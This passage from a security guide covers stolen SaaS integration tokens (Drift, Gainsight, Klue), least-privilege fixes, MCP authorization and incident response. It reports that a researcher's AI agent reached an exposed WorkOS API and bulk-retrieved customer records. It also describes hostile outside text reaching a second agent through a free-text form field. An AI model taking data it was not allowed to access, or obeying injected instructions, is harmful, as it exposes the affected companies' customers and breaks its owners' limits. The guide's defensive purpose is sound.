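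The Drift theft shows that a link like C → K may or may not give attackers further access. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had included when asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The attackers had also tested a Cloudflare token of unknown origin three days before they entered the company's Salesforce data, but it was invalid. At the outsourcing company Telus Digital, the link apparently worked. TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* reports ShinyHunters' claim that it found Google Cloud credentials in the Drift data and used them to download a large data store. The company confirmed a breach, but the account of how it happened comes from the attackers.

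Two cases are too few to estimate what share of keys still work, but the website study gives a rough starting value. Demir and colleagues tested the keys they found, and 283 of 1,515 apparent AWS keys (19%) still worked, as did 277 of 654 (42%) for the payment service Stripe. Owners had already revoked or replaced most of the others. The percentages may differ for keys in support cases, which may be older or newer than keys on websites.

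A reviewer should not assume that owners revoke a key once they know it has leaked. Of the 1,175 monitored keys that worked when the researchers began notifying owners, 865 still worked two weeks later and 660 still worked after nearly six months.

A single link may also represent many keys. If the support cases contain 36 old keys for K and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%.

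Some probabilities stand for facts that the company could check. Scanning the support cases for a working key for K, for example, is a better use of time than debating whether 0.3 should be 0.4. If the scan finds one, C → K has a probability of 1, and the expected loss rises to 2,500,000 until someone revokes the key. If the reviewer can rule one out, the expected loss falls to 1,220,000.

The reviewer can calculate several scenarios for links that nobody can check, such as those inside a vendor. Taipale and Lainio recommend this when a company is unsure how its credentials depend on one another. Their model takes probabilities as inputs. If the same fix is best in every plausible scenario, the exact probabilities matter little.

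### Why independence may fail

Researchers who score attack graphs often assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. *FASHION* (2019), a study of secure network configuration, notes that overlapping paths can violate this assumption, but that researchers keep it because correlated probabilities make the problem much harder.

Overlap between routes can be handled on its own by first working out the chance of reaching D, as above. In the example, the mail and code routes to K both use D → K. A reviewer who treats the three routes to K as independent gets 1 − (0.7 × 0.88 × 0.7) = 0.569 instead of 0.552, because this treats the shared link as if it could fail on one route and work on the other.

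On a larger map, simulating is easier than calculating the exact answer. A script marks each link as working or broken at random, according to its probability, then runs the search and adds up the records. The average over 10,000 runs of this example will usually be within about 20,000 records of the exact answer.

Common causes are harder to handle. Suppose the support cases and the deployment platform contain the same key for K, which still works with probability 0.6. Anyone who controls D finds the key, and anyone who reads the cases finds it with probability 0.5. Each link into K then has the same probability as before (0.6 for D → K, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for C → K), but if the key no longer works, both routes fail together. The attacker reaches K with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.48, and the expected loss is 1,460,000 instead of 1,604,000.

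By contrast, a common cause along a single route raises the probability that the whole route works. The route from R through D to K works with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if its two links are independent. If one careless administrator set up both, so that D → K works whenever R → D does, the probability is 0.5.

Without any assumption about dependence, the probabilities in the table allow an expected loss between 1,100,000 and 2,300,000 records. The probability that the attacker reaches K is at least 0.3, the chance that C → K works, and at most 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the sum for the two links into K. Taipale and Lainio use the same kind of upper limit. The sum of the probabilities of all the events that could expose a service is never lower than the true risk, whatever the dependence, and is close to the exact figure when the probabilities are small.

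### Did the Drift breach have a tenfold blast radius?

A published "blast radius" may measure something other than a sum of this kind. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) uses the term for the share of a network that an attacker could expect to take over, averaged across all starting points. That average is about 34% for the six nodes in the example. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) defines it as a score from 0 to 1 for how far apart an account's permissions lie within a company's cloud. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also measures a distance, and gives one AI agent an effective radius four times its direct one. None of these figures can be converted into a number of records or into one another.

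The best-known multiplier for the Drift breach comes from Obsidian Security's *UNC6395*, which uses it for three different claims. A heading calls the breach ten times "more damaging". The text says it affected ten times as many organisations as earlier Salesforce breaches that used phishing and help-desk calls. A summary extends the multiplier to attacks through integrations in general. Only the second claim makes a comparison specific enough to check, and the company gives no number for the earlier breaches.

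With over 700 organisations on the Drift side, a ratio of ten implies about 70 on the other. Published counts give very different ratios.

| Drift count | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Over 700 possibly affected | About 20 in the telephone campaign, as of June 2025 | About 35 |
| 22 that had confirmed by early September 2025 | The same 20 | About 1 |
| Over 700 possibly affected | 300 to 400 claimed in a direct campaign, March 2026 | About 2 |

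Google supplied both the 700 and the 20. According to CyberScoop, the 700 were "potentially impacted organizations", so some may have lost nothing. The estimate of 20, which CyberScoop reported in June, came before the telephone campaign's later victims were known. The campaign's true number of victims by August was probably higher, so Obsidian's ratio may well be about right for this one comparison.

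Breaching a vendor does not always expose more companies than attacking them directly. In March 2026, attackers collected data from public Salesforce sites that gave anonymous visitors too much access, without going through a vendor. Salesforce's *Protecting Your Data* confirms the campaign. Williams (2026), in *Salesforce guest flaws fuel large-scale data harvesting*, reports that ShinyHunters claimed 300 to 400 victims, a number nobody has verified. If the claim is even roughly true, this campaign reached more companies than the attackers behind the Klue breach claim to have reached.

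The number of companies also doesn't measure damage, only how many customers' tokens Drift held. A customer deciding what to do about its own token needs to know what it could reach. Obsidian Security's June 2026 account of its investigation still contrasts attacks on one company at a time with a single breach that had more than 700 victims, but leaves out the tenfold figure.

### Signs of a poor estimate

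Obsidian Security's *Anatomy of a SaaS Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) states that AI agents move about 16 times more data than a person and that about 90% of them have too many permissions. It does not specify which agents or people these figures are based on or how the figures were measured, so a company can't apply them to its own agents.

An estimate is also suspect if it relies on someone's memory of what a token can do. Demir and colleagues contacted a developer whose firmware runs in radio transmitters from many manufacturers. The developer replied that the exposed GitHub credentials could only read public repositories, but a check showed that they had full access. The reviewer should ask when someone last tested the token's permissions, and with which calls.

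If the total equals the direct part for every token in a report, the company may have unusually well-separated systems, but more likely nobody looked for further links. Totals can also be too precise. The arithmetic behind the example's 1,604,000 is correct, but the probabilities are invented, so an honest summary would be "about 1.6 million, possibly from 1.1 to 2.3 million".

A quick way to test a blast-radius estimate is to ask whoever produced it to remove one link and run it again. They should be able to predict roughly what will change and name the path behind any large number. If they can't, they probably took the number from a product's dashboard, and the next step is to find out what that product counts.

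## Choosing which permissions and links to remove

A company can rarely close every path on its trust map at once, so it has to choose which to close first. The table lists six changes, roughly in order of how much they achieve for the effort. All of them apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving each connection only the permissions its task needs.

| Change | Links it removes or prevents | Main cost | How it can fail |
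|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unused grants | Stored tokens that nobody needs | Time spent asking owners | A yearly job breaks, or an employee grants the permission again |
| Narrow scopes | From a token to data its task does not use | Testing, and new consent from users | The platform offers only broad scopes |
| Split a shared integration account | From one service's credential to other services' data | More accounts to pay for and maintain | One vendor stores all the new credentials together |
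| Remove secrets from business data | From readable records to the accounts whose keys they contain | Scanning, and replacing keys in live systems | Someone pastes in a new key next week |
| Require administrator approval | New grants by employees | Administrators' time, and delays | Old grants remain, and one approval may cover everyone |
| Separate agents that read outside text from agents that act | From an outsider's message to sending or changing data | Lost features and more design work | Hostile text passes from one agent to the other |

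The best order depends on the company. If its customers often paste keys into support tickets, removing those keys may matter more than anything else in the table.

### Making the six changes

The company should delete unused grants first, because nobody loses a feature. Confirming that a grant is unused is harder, since a six-month log may miss an export run only for the annual accounts. The application's owner can usually name the yearly jobs. On platforms that allow it, suspending the application for a month before deleting the grant will reveal more frequent jobs that the owner forgot. Deleting the grant does not remove data the vendor has already copied, so the company should ask the vendor to delete that separately.

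An administrator can narrow a token's permissions by comparing its scopes with the API calls it made over the past three months, then asking the owner about any unused scopes. In the worked example, limiting one token to sales opportunities more than halved the expected loss. Some applications request a fixed set of scopes and don't work with fewer. The administrator may still be able to limit their access by restricting the integration account, because its token can't reach records that the account can't open.

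Splitting an account helps when several services share it. Suppose a reporting tool, a billing tool and an AI assistant share an account that can open contacts, invoices and contracts, but each needs only one of these. A credential stolen from any of the services opens all three types of record. If each service has its own account, limited to the records it needs, a stolen credential opens only one type. The gain is smaller if one vendor runs all three services, because an intruder in its systems may take all three credentials. Even then, the platform's log will show which service made each call, and an administrator can disable one service's account without stopping the others.

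When a scan finds a key in a support ticket, the owner should replace the key before anyone deletes the text. Deleting the text leaves the key working, and copies may remain in email notifications and old exports. Scanning tickets as they arrive catches later mistakes, though a scanner will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

Requiring administrator approval doesn't remove existing links, though it would have made someone at Vercel look at the "Allow All" request before granting it. But if approval takes weeks, employees may use personal accounts that administrators can't see.

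Central approval of AI connectors is becoming easier. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that an MCP extension for central approval was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, employees inherit access through their existing groups and roles. Administrators can therefore avoid giving people unnecessary access by approving connectors for smaller groups. If only 30 people in a group of 500 will use a connector, approving it for the whole group could give the other 470 access they don't need.

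Separating agents takes the most design work. At the manufacturer, one agent with no access to private data and no way to send messages could read price enquiries and enter the product, quantity and delivery date in a form. Ordinary software would check that the product is in the catalogue and the quantity is a number, and a second agent would use the form to prepare a quote. If the form has a free-text "notes" field, an outsider's instructions can pass through it to the second agent, and the separation gives little protection. Without that field, a person has to handle any enquiry that doesn't fit the form.

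### Short lifetimes and refresh rotation

These changes reduce what a token permits. Several other technical controls make a stolen token harder to use, and the simplest is to give tokens a short lifetime.

An access token has to be very short-lived to do much to prevent a theft like the one at Cloudflare, which takes about three minutes. If a thief takes a token at a random moment and uses it at once, an hour-long token has at least three minutes left in 95% of cases (57/60). This falls to 80% for a 15-minute token and 40% for a five-minute one. With five-minute tokens, the vendor must renew each connection 288 times a day, compared with 24 for hour-long tokens, and a thief with a working refresh token can renew access too.

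Refresh rotation cancels each refresh token once it is used. If a thief uses a stolen token first, rotation ends the thief's access only when the vendor's server next presents that cancelled token. If the thief uses it at 2 a.m. and the server next renews its access at 3 a.m., the thief has an hour of access. In a dormant integration, the server never presents the old token, so the thief can keep renewing access undetected, which is another reason to delete unused grants.

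Rotation can also break a working connection. If a network fault blocks the reply containing the new token, the vendor's server will try again with the old one, and the authorization server treats the reuse as a sign of theft. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation for clients that can't store a secret securely and recommends short-lived access tokens for all clients.

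### Binding a token to its holder's key

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) prevents a thief from using a token without the client's private key. For the manufacturer's mail assistant, it would work like this:

1. The vendor's server creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
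3. For each API call, it signs a fresh proof that names the address it is calling.
4. The mail API checks the proof against the key tied to the token, and rejects the call if they do not match.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software to developers, notes that DPoP became a standard in September 2023 and can bind refresh tokens as well as access tokens. The social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request. Mutual TLS binds tokens to a certificate instead. The vendor's server proves that it holds the certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't need to sign each call.

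Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) argues that DPoP prevents the replay of stolen tokens, which was the central problem in the Drift theft. This works only if the thief doesn't also get the key each token is bound to. The Drift attackers were inside the cloud environment that held the tokens, so they might also have found a key stored there as an ordinary file. A hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key is safer. Customers can't add key binding on their own, because both the vendor and the platform must support it.

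### Network allowlists and Okta's experience with Drift

A network allowlist allows a token to be used only from certain internet addresses. The vendor publishes the addresses its servers use, the customer's administrator enters them in the platform, and the platform rejects calls from any other address.

Okta used Drift, and the attackers had a token for Okta's Salesforce data. After learning of the theft, Okta searched its logs and found failed attempts to use the token from an address Okta had not permitted. It later found that these attempts matched the signs of the attack that Google had published. CyberScoop quotes David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, describing a "short burst of attempts".

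This is good evidence for allowlists, even though it comes from one company that sells security products. The same attackers used tokens from the same theft against many companies, and Okta's logs record the refusal that stopped them. The evidence from the next breach, the Gainsight theft, is weaker because *First Drift, now Gainsight* (Okta, 2025) reports that Okta escaped again but credits a set of controls and describes no blocked attempt.

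Setting up allowlists is laborious. CyberScoop describes it as manual work that needs input from every vendor in the chain. Okta also restricted its own employees' access, so it had to route them all through a private network with fixed addresses. Many platforms don't offer allowlists. An allowlist is also less useful if a vendor's servers share a large range of cloud addresses with other companies, because an attacker may be able to rent a server in the same range.

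### Audience limits, token exchange and detailed requests

An audience limit on a token names the service for which the authorization server issued it, and every other service should reject the token. Suppose the manufacturer's calendar and file servers both trust the company's authorization server. If neither checks the audience, an attacker who controls the calendar server can take an employee's token and use it at the file server. With the check, the file server rejects tokens meant for the calendar, though the limit doesn't protect the calendar itself.

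Token exchange lets a service get a new token for each step. For example, an MCP server receives an employee's token and needs a file from the company's document store. It sends the token to the authorization server and asks for a new one that can only read files. The authorization server checks whether the MCP server may act for this employee in the document store and, if so, issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The MCP server therefore doesn't have to store a refresh token for every employee.

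Token exchange works most easily when both services trust the same authorization server. In a newer method for services run by different companies, the customer's login service signs a short-lived statement that an employee may use a specific client at a specific platform, and the platform exchanges that statement for its own access token. WorkOS reports that the method was still an IETF draft in May 2026, although the MCP extension for central approval already uses it. Atlassian, which makes project-management software, offers the method in a private beta and still issues its own scoped tokens.

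In a detailed authorization request, the client replaces a general scope with a structured description of the access it needs. Instead of "read files", it could request permission to read one folder until six o'clock. The platform has to understand and enforce each field, so a detailed request doesn't help if the platform recognises only "read files". Model Context Protocol still lists such requests, and separate scopes for each tool, as matters for discussion.

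### When the attacker's code runs inside the vendor

Several of these controls are much weaker against an intruder who can run code in the vendor's own service, as at Klue.

| Control | Token copied and used elsewhere | Attacker's code runs inside the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Short access-token lifetime | Limits the time available | Little help, because the code can take each new token |
| Refresh rotation | Can reveal the theft and end access | Little help, because the code can use the newest token |
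| DPoP or mutual TLS | Blocks use without the key | Ends the attacker's access once the intruder is out, if the key can't be copied |
| Network allowlist | Blocks calls from other addresses | Does not block calls from the vendor's own servers |
| Audience limit | Confines the token to one service | The same limit applies |
| Token exchange | Limits the time and the permissions | Protects employees who are inactive during the break-in, if the vendor stores no refresh tokens |
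| Narrow scopes or detailed requests | Limit what the thief can do | The same limit applies |

If the attackers queried the platforms of Klue's customers from outside Klue's network, an allowlist would have blocked the queries. But the attackers could have changed the code again to run the queries on Klue's servers. Okta argues that such controls make attacks take more effort and give defenders time. This matters when a thief has tokens for hundreds of companies and must get past the controls at each one.

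Token exchange would have been hard to use at Klue. An integration that copies data overnight needs access when no employee is present, so the vendor usually has to store a lasting credential. Customers facing an intruder with this much control depend mainly on having granted few permissions and on the vendor limiting who can change the code.

### MCP's authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no formal authorization rules. DDIdentity's *MCP Authentication*, a developer's blog post, explains that early servers ran on the user's computer and read their credentials from its settings. This no longer worked once servers moved to the cloud.

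The Model Context Protocol added optional rules based on OAuth in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). These rules required PKCE but had no audience check and did not forbid a server from passing a token on. The June 2025 revision required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, according to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026). The November revision introduced a way for clients to request further scopes when an operation needs them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025).

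Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the protocol's latest revision, dated 28 July 2026. Before redeeming an authorization code, the client must now check that the authorization server named in the reply, if one is named, is the one it contacted. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server. The revision discourages the automatic client registration behind the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found, but allows it for compatibility with older servers. In the preferred replacement, the client's ID is a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the client.

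The ban on forwarding tokens follows from the audience check. If a document store accepts an employee's token forwarded by an MCP server, it is accepting a token meant for another service, and any other server that receives the token can use it there too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the store's log may record the wrong caller, and that a thief could use the MCP server as a relay for stolen tokens. The ban does not limit the scopes of the server's own token for the store, so a reviewer has to check those separately.

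Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients can gradually gain permissions beyond a narrow initial grant. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to request only the scopes an operation needs. When a later operation needs more, the client requests the new scopes along with all those it requested before. An assistant that reads files every day and deletes one file in March may therefore still be able to delete files in December. If the server doesn't specify the scopes for the first request, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the basic scopes, but a careless developer may include all of them. A reviewer should check the scopes a token has now, not only those in the original approval.

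Authorization is still optional in MCP. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found about 2,000 servers, all without authentication. In the larger 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, about 41% of servers lacked it. The samples differ, so the improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest.

Ordinary MCP tokens also still work for whoever holds them. In an August 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed finishing DPoP support, agent identity and token exchange as planned work. Tigera points out that 200 agents in one application share a single client identity, and that the protocol has no check on whether a particular tool call is appropriate and doesn't require a record of it. These gaps are real, though Tigera sells a product that checks and records tool calls.

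### Research on agent permissions

Researchers are trying to make permissions shrink automatically as agents pass work to one another. If each party in a chain has a set of permissions C, the last agent's effective permissions are

E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose an employee can read mail, read contracts and send mail. The employee's agent can only read mail and contracts. It asks for help from a second agent, which has permission to read contracts and send mail. For this task, the second agent can only read contracts, because that is the only permission all three share.

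Tallam proposes this rule as part of a larger design in which a central service checks an agent's plan and each of its actions. The service can also narrow an action, pause it or ask a person. A prototype of the rule engine calculated the permissions correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam did not test the full design with working agents, so its effect on attacks and ordinary work is unknown.

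Prakash built a token that enforces a similar rule. Each agent adds a signed section that may only remove permissions, and the receiving service rejects the token if any section widens them. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added 2.35 milliseconds to a task with several agents, less than 0.1% of the total time. These attacks targeted the token system itself, and an agent that follows an outsider's instructions can still misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

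Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, address links that appear only after an inventory is made. For example, an agent with permission to start a cloud server may start one that comes with an administrator's credential. Their system checks what each newly acquired resource can do before letting the agent use it. It can also enforce combined limits, such as allowing an agent to read sensitive data or publish, but not both.

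The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases with real software, the two harmless sequences finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized program. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the system works only if every action passes through it. They also examined 32 sets of information from five sources, and none contained everything their check needs.

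*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and recommends deciding on authorization at each tool call, taking the user's task into account. It describes two problems as unsolved: enforcing these decisions while an agent works, and limiting what the agent can accumulate over many permitted calls. Without such a limit, an agent allowed to open any single customer record could open all 500,000. The paper's architecture is a proposal and has not been tested as a product.

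### Whether platforms or customers should bear the duty

Customers can use some of these controls only if the platform provides them. A customer can't narrow a scope that the platform doesn't divide or require DPoP from an API that doesn't support it. A change by the platform can also protect thousands of customers, many of them without a security team. Okta has required a set of controls from its critical suppliers since late 2023, but some still don't provide them, and a firm of 40 people has far less influence than Okta.

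The argument for making customers responsible is that only they know what a connection is for. Salesforce can't tell, for example, whether a company's chat agent needs old support cases. Customers may also leave protections unused. Okta reports that Salesforce supported IP address restrictions before the breaches, and that Salesloft and Gainsight had both published their addresses by then. The Drift attackers may still have reached more than 700 companies, and most of them had presumably not set a restriction.

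Okta's *Secure by design* (2026) calls for shared responsibility and recommends a protocol for central approval that Okta's own products support. Sharing responsibility makes sense if each side does what only it can do. Platforms should provide narrow scopes, key binding and address restrictions, and turn them on by default where they can. Customers should decide who needs which data and remove the rest. The Drift case strongly supports protective defaults, because the necessary setting existed but hardly anyone seems to have used it. A default allowlist would sometimes cut off customers when a vendor moves its servers, so vendors would have to announce new addresses in advance.

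### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose of a general agent

People use a general agent partly for tasks that nobody planned. If it can only read one folder and fill in one form, an ordinary program may do the job more reliably. Narrow permissions can also stop an agent while its user is away. *Out-of-Band, Just-in-time Auth for MCP* (Dissanayaka, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stops at lunchtime because its token has expired and the login service needs a person at a browser.

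An agent can be capable of many tasks without having permission for all of them at once. It could receive access to the customer database when a task needs it and lose that access when the task ends, but someone has to decide whether to grant it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that when MCP requests extra permissions, a valid grant does not establish that the user wanted the action. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so frequent requests are a poor solution.

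One alternative is to set the agent's permissions before it reads any outside content. Tallam describes CaMeL, a system that works out the steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't add new ones. A task such as "do whatever this email asks" is hard to handle this way because the steps are in the email.

The experiment by Maloyan and Namiot gives a rough idea of the trade-off between security and task completion. Requiring approval for data flows between servers reduced successful attacks by about four percentage points for each point lost in completed tasks. Going from approval to a complete ban reduced attacks by less than one point for each point lost. Moderate restrictions therefore offered a much better trade-off than a complete ban, at least with models from 2024.

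For most companies, a few agents with different permissions are probably better than one with access to everything. A general assistant can work with internal documents, while agents that read outside email get narrower access. If a task needs private data, outside text and the ability to send data out of the company, a person should approve what the agent sends.

### A checklist before approving a connection

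The reviewer should write down the evidence for each answer and treat a vendor's assurance as weaker evidence than a test. If nobody can answer the first two questions, the company should not approve the connection.

1. **Who owns the connection, and what task does it perform?** The owner names the task in one sentence and sets a date on which the approval ends.
2. **Which permissions does the task need?** The owner lists the data and actions, and the reviewer compares them with the scopes and the account behind the token. A test call to something outside the task should fail.
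3. **Does the grant cover one person, a group or the whole company?** It should cover only the people who will use it.
4. **What new paths would it create?** The reviewer adds the connection to the trust map, searches again and names every important target that has become reachable.
5. **Does the data contain working keys or passwords?** A scan of tickets and documents comes before approval, and owners replace any keys it finds.
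6. **Can an agent combine outside text, private data and a way to send or change things?** If so, the company separates the agents or has a person approve the risky actions.
7. **Would a stolen token work from another network?** The reviewer tries a test token from an address outside the allowlist. If the platform has no allowlist, the company grants fewer permissions.
8. **How long do the tokens last, and does a key protect them?** The vendor explains where it stores the refresh tokens and the key, and whether an intruder could copy both.
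9. **If the connection uses MCP, does the server reject tokens meant for other services?** It should also use its own narrow credential for the platform behind it.
10. **Who can change the vendor's code that handles the tokens?** A good answer includes a second person's approval for every change.
11. **Can the company end the access by itself?** An administrator revokes the connection on a test account and confirms that both the access token and the refresh token stop working.

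## Detecting a misused integration and revoking its access

A thief's activity with a stolen token looks much like that of the integration the token was issued to. The platform receives a valid token from an application that the company approved, so alerts for suspicious logins have little to detect. Reading thousands of customer records may not stand out either, because many integrations exist to do that. Microsoft investigated several campaigns against Salesforce customers and found that the thieves' activity often looked the same as ordinary use.

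During the Klue breach, an automated script pulled records from Salesforce for almost 24 hours without setting off the usual alarms. The ReliaQuest report *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) explains that companies watch integration accounts far less closely than employees' accounts.

Most integrations are more predictable than people, which gives defenders an advantage. A nightly synchronisation job reads the same kinds of record from the same servers with the same software, so a change is easier to spot than in an employee's activity. This is less true of an AI agent, which chooses what to read for each task.

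### Signs of misuse

Attackers left five main signs in the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts. Each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Example | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual query volume | Klue: almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes | A first synchronisation or a yearly report |
| Objects (types of record) the integration never read before | Drift: a request for a list of every object in the database | The vendor added a feature |
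| New network origin | Gainsight: calls from outside Gainsight's addresses | The vendor moved its servers |
| New client software | Klue: a different Python library from the usual one | The vendor updated its program |
| Deleted query jobs | Drift: the thief deleted an export job 24 seconds after it finished | The integration tidies up after itself |

The thief who took Cloudflare's support cases used a single bulk job that ran for three minutes and 22 seconds, so an alarm should count the records returned as well as the queries. Theft through ordinary queries is easier to notice because Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026). Taking 500,000 records that way requires at least 250 requests.

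An alarm triggered by requests for unfamiliar objects can give a much earlier warning than one based on data volume. One second after first logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data, the thief asked for the list of objects. Over the next two days, the thief counted accounts and users, studied how staff handled cases and looked up the API usage limits. The export came four and a half days after the first login, so an alarm on the first request would have given Cloudflare days to respond, rather than the roughly three minutes a volume alarm would have allowed.

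Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also found bursts of failed requests in the Klue theft. The attackers asked for whole tables that were too large to return or that the integration account had no permission to read. A working integration seldom makes such requests. Narrow permissions therefore help with detection too, because they make a thief's broad requests fail.

A record of the network origins and client software an integration normally uses is more useful than a list of those used by known attackers. The attacker in the Cloudflare theft switched to a new address for the export, and Microsoft had to remove two addresses from its published list after learning that they belonged to a researcher. *The impact of the Klue breach on Tines and our customers* (Kinsella, 2026) gives the software name and version that Klue's integration normally reports, python-httpx/0.28.1, so a customer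 can search for Klue traffic that reports anything else. An attacker could copy this value, since the caller chooses what to report, but the Klue attackers did not.

Deleting a job does not necessarily delete the evidence. Larsen and colleagues found that the logs survived in the Drift thefts, and Cloudflare used them to reconstruct the export of its data. The deletion is also suspicious if the integration has never deleted a job before.

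A company with many integrations can't investigate every sign. Suppose it has 100 integrations and each of the five signs appears by chance on 1% of days. If the signs are independent, about five integrations a day will show at least one, but only about one every ten days will show two or more. The company could immediately investigate any integration that shows two or more signs and review single signs weekly. In practice, signs will coincide more often, because a vendor that moves its servers may update its software on the same day. Some single signs, such as a request for every object by an integration that needs only two, deserve immediate investigation.

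### Who noticed and how long it took

The table covers the period in which someone misused access to customers' data. It does not include earlier activity inside the vendor, which in the Drift case began five months before the thefts.

| Incident | First known misuse | Who noticed | Time until access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 8 August 2025 | Not published | 12 days for Salesforce; up to 20 for mail |
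| Gainsight | 22 October 2025, when someone tested stolen tokens | Salesforce, on 19 November | About four weeks |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Not published | Context.ai found its intruder in March 2026; who noticed at Vercel is not published | Not published |
| Klue | 11 June 2026 | Salesforce, which warned Klue on 12 June | About a day |
| WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | An employee, on 30 October | Five days |

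Salesforce had a better view than any single customer in the Gainsight and Klue cases, because it could see unusual use of one vendor's tokens across many companies at once. ReliaQuest also found the Klue activity while monitoring its customers' systems, but it is unclear whether it did so before Salesforce. Early accounts credited Klue with the discovery, but Klue's later summary of CrowdStrike's investigation credits Salesforce. Klue had little reason to invent a version that makes its own monitoring look worse.

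According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, someone tested about 250 tokens in bulk on 22 October, then used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. An alarm triggered by one vendor's tokens arriving together from an unfamiliar location might have given Salesforce more than three weeks' warning.

The tokens were also old. People claiming to be the attackers sent 285 of them to Mandiant, which found that customers had issued them between October 2017 and August 2023. By late November 2025, only about 23% still existed in Gainsight's systems. This counts against ShinyHunters' claim that it entered Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, since an intruder in the live systems that autumn could not have found the whole set. The group might still have found an old copy elsewhere. Gainsight's logs cover only one year, so the original leak will probably remain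 unexplained.

Most of the signs of misuse were missing in the WorkOS incident. WorkOS's sales staff used an internal tool that combined customer records with support and messaging data. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the tool's API was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. An outsider, which turned out to be a security researcher's AI agent, first accessed the API on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. The researcher confirmed deleting the data.

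The customer database received these queries from the company's own tool, so an alarm there for new addresses or client software would probably not have gone off. An employee discovered the activity by noticing an unusually high volume of queries to one of the connected systems, but only after the bulk retrieval had ended. The tool did not limit how fast it answered requests. A limit would have slowed the retrieval and given staff a better chance of interrupting it.

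### What to do first

The company should disable the application at the platform before it starts investigating. This stops both the thief and the vendor's legitimate service, and the company can do it without knowing how the token leaked. An intruder can finish exporting data in minutes, which leaves little time to watch them and learn more first, as some investigators prefer. The company loses little evidence by acting immediately, at least in Salesforce, where FINRA notes that logs of API activity remain available after someone revokes a token.

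ReliaQuest sells software that automatically disables a misused integration, and McCabe and Feminella say it cuts response time to seconds. Automatic disabling makes sense where a false alarm would only delay a sales report. A person should probably decide whether to disable an integration that sends orders to a factory.

Next, the company should revoke the refresh tokens as well as the access tokens, or the thief can get back in as soon as someone re-enables the application. It should also end active sessions and replace the integration account's password and any client secret it controls. RH-ISAC's *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026), an alert from a retail and hospitality security group, warns that revoking the integration may not be enough. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed Salesloft's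 software and browser extensions from its systems.

The third job is to replace every working secret in the exposed data. Cloudflare wrote a scanner that looked for known key formats and for strings random enough to be keys. Cloudflare replaced the tokens it had issued as soon as the scanner found them, but customers had to replace any other passwords they had pasted into a support case.

Secrets can still work after the account or project that held them is deleted. Vercel warned customers that compromised secrets might still give access to their live systems after they deleted their Vercel projects, and told them to replace the secrets first. Deleting the account or project can also erase the only list of secrets that need replacing.

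The company then follows the trust map outward from the vendor and from each exposed secret. In the Drift case, a company that checked only Salesforce would have missed the stolen mail tokens, which Larsen and colleagues did not confirm until eight days after Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens. Cloudflare went beyond its confirmed losses and disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, then reconnected them one by one with new secrets and stricter controls. This takes a lot of work, but it is reasonable when nobody yet knows how far the attacker has gone.

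Investigators should widen their log searches. Vercel found more compromised accounts only after it added new indicators of compromise to its search and examined every logged read of an environment variable.

Notification is the last step, but it should not wait for the investigation to end. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and formally notified affected customers on 2 September, so passwords in their support cases could have stayed in use for ten more days. A company can send a short first notice as soon as it knows which customers' data the token could read. The notice should name the systems, the dates and the credentials to replace. Contracts and data-protection laws may set an earlier deadline.

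### Four missed credentials at Cloudflare in 2023

Replacing nearly all stolen credentials can still leave a thief with access. In October 2023, an intruder at Okta obtained credentials for Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare tried to replace all of them, numbering in the thousands, but missed one service token and three integration accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had mistakenly believed these four were unused.

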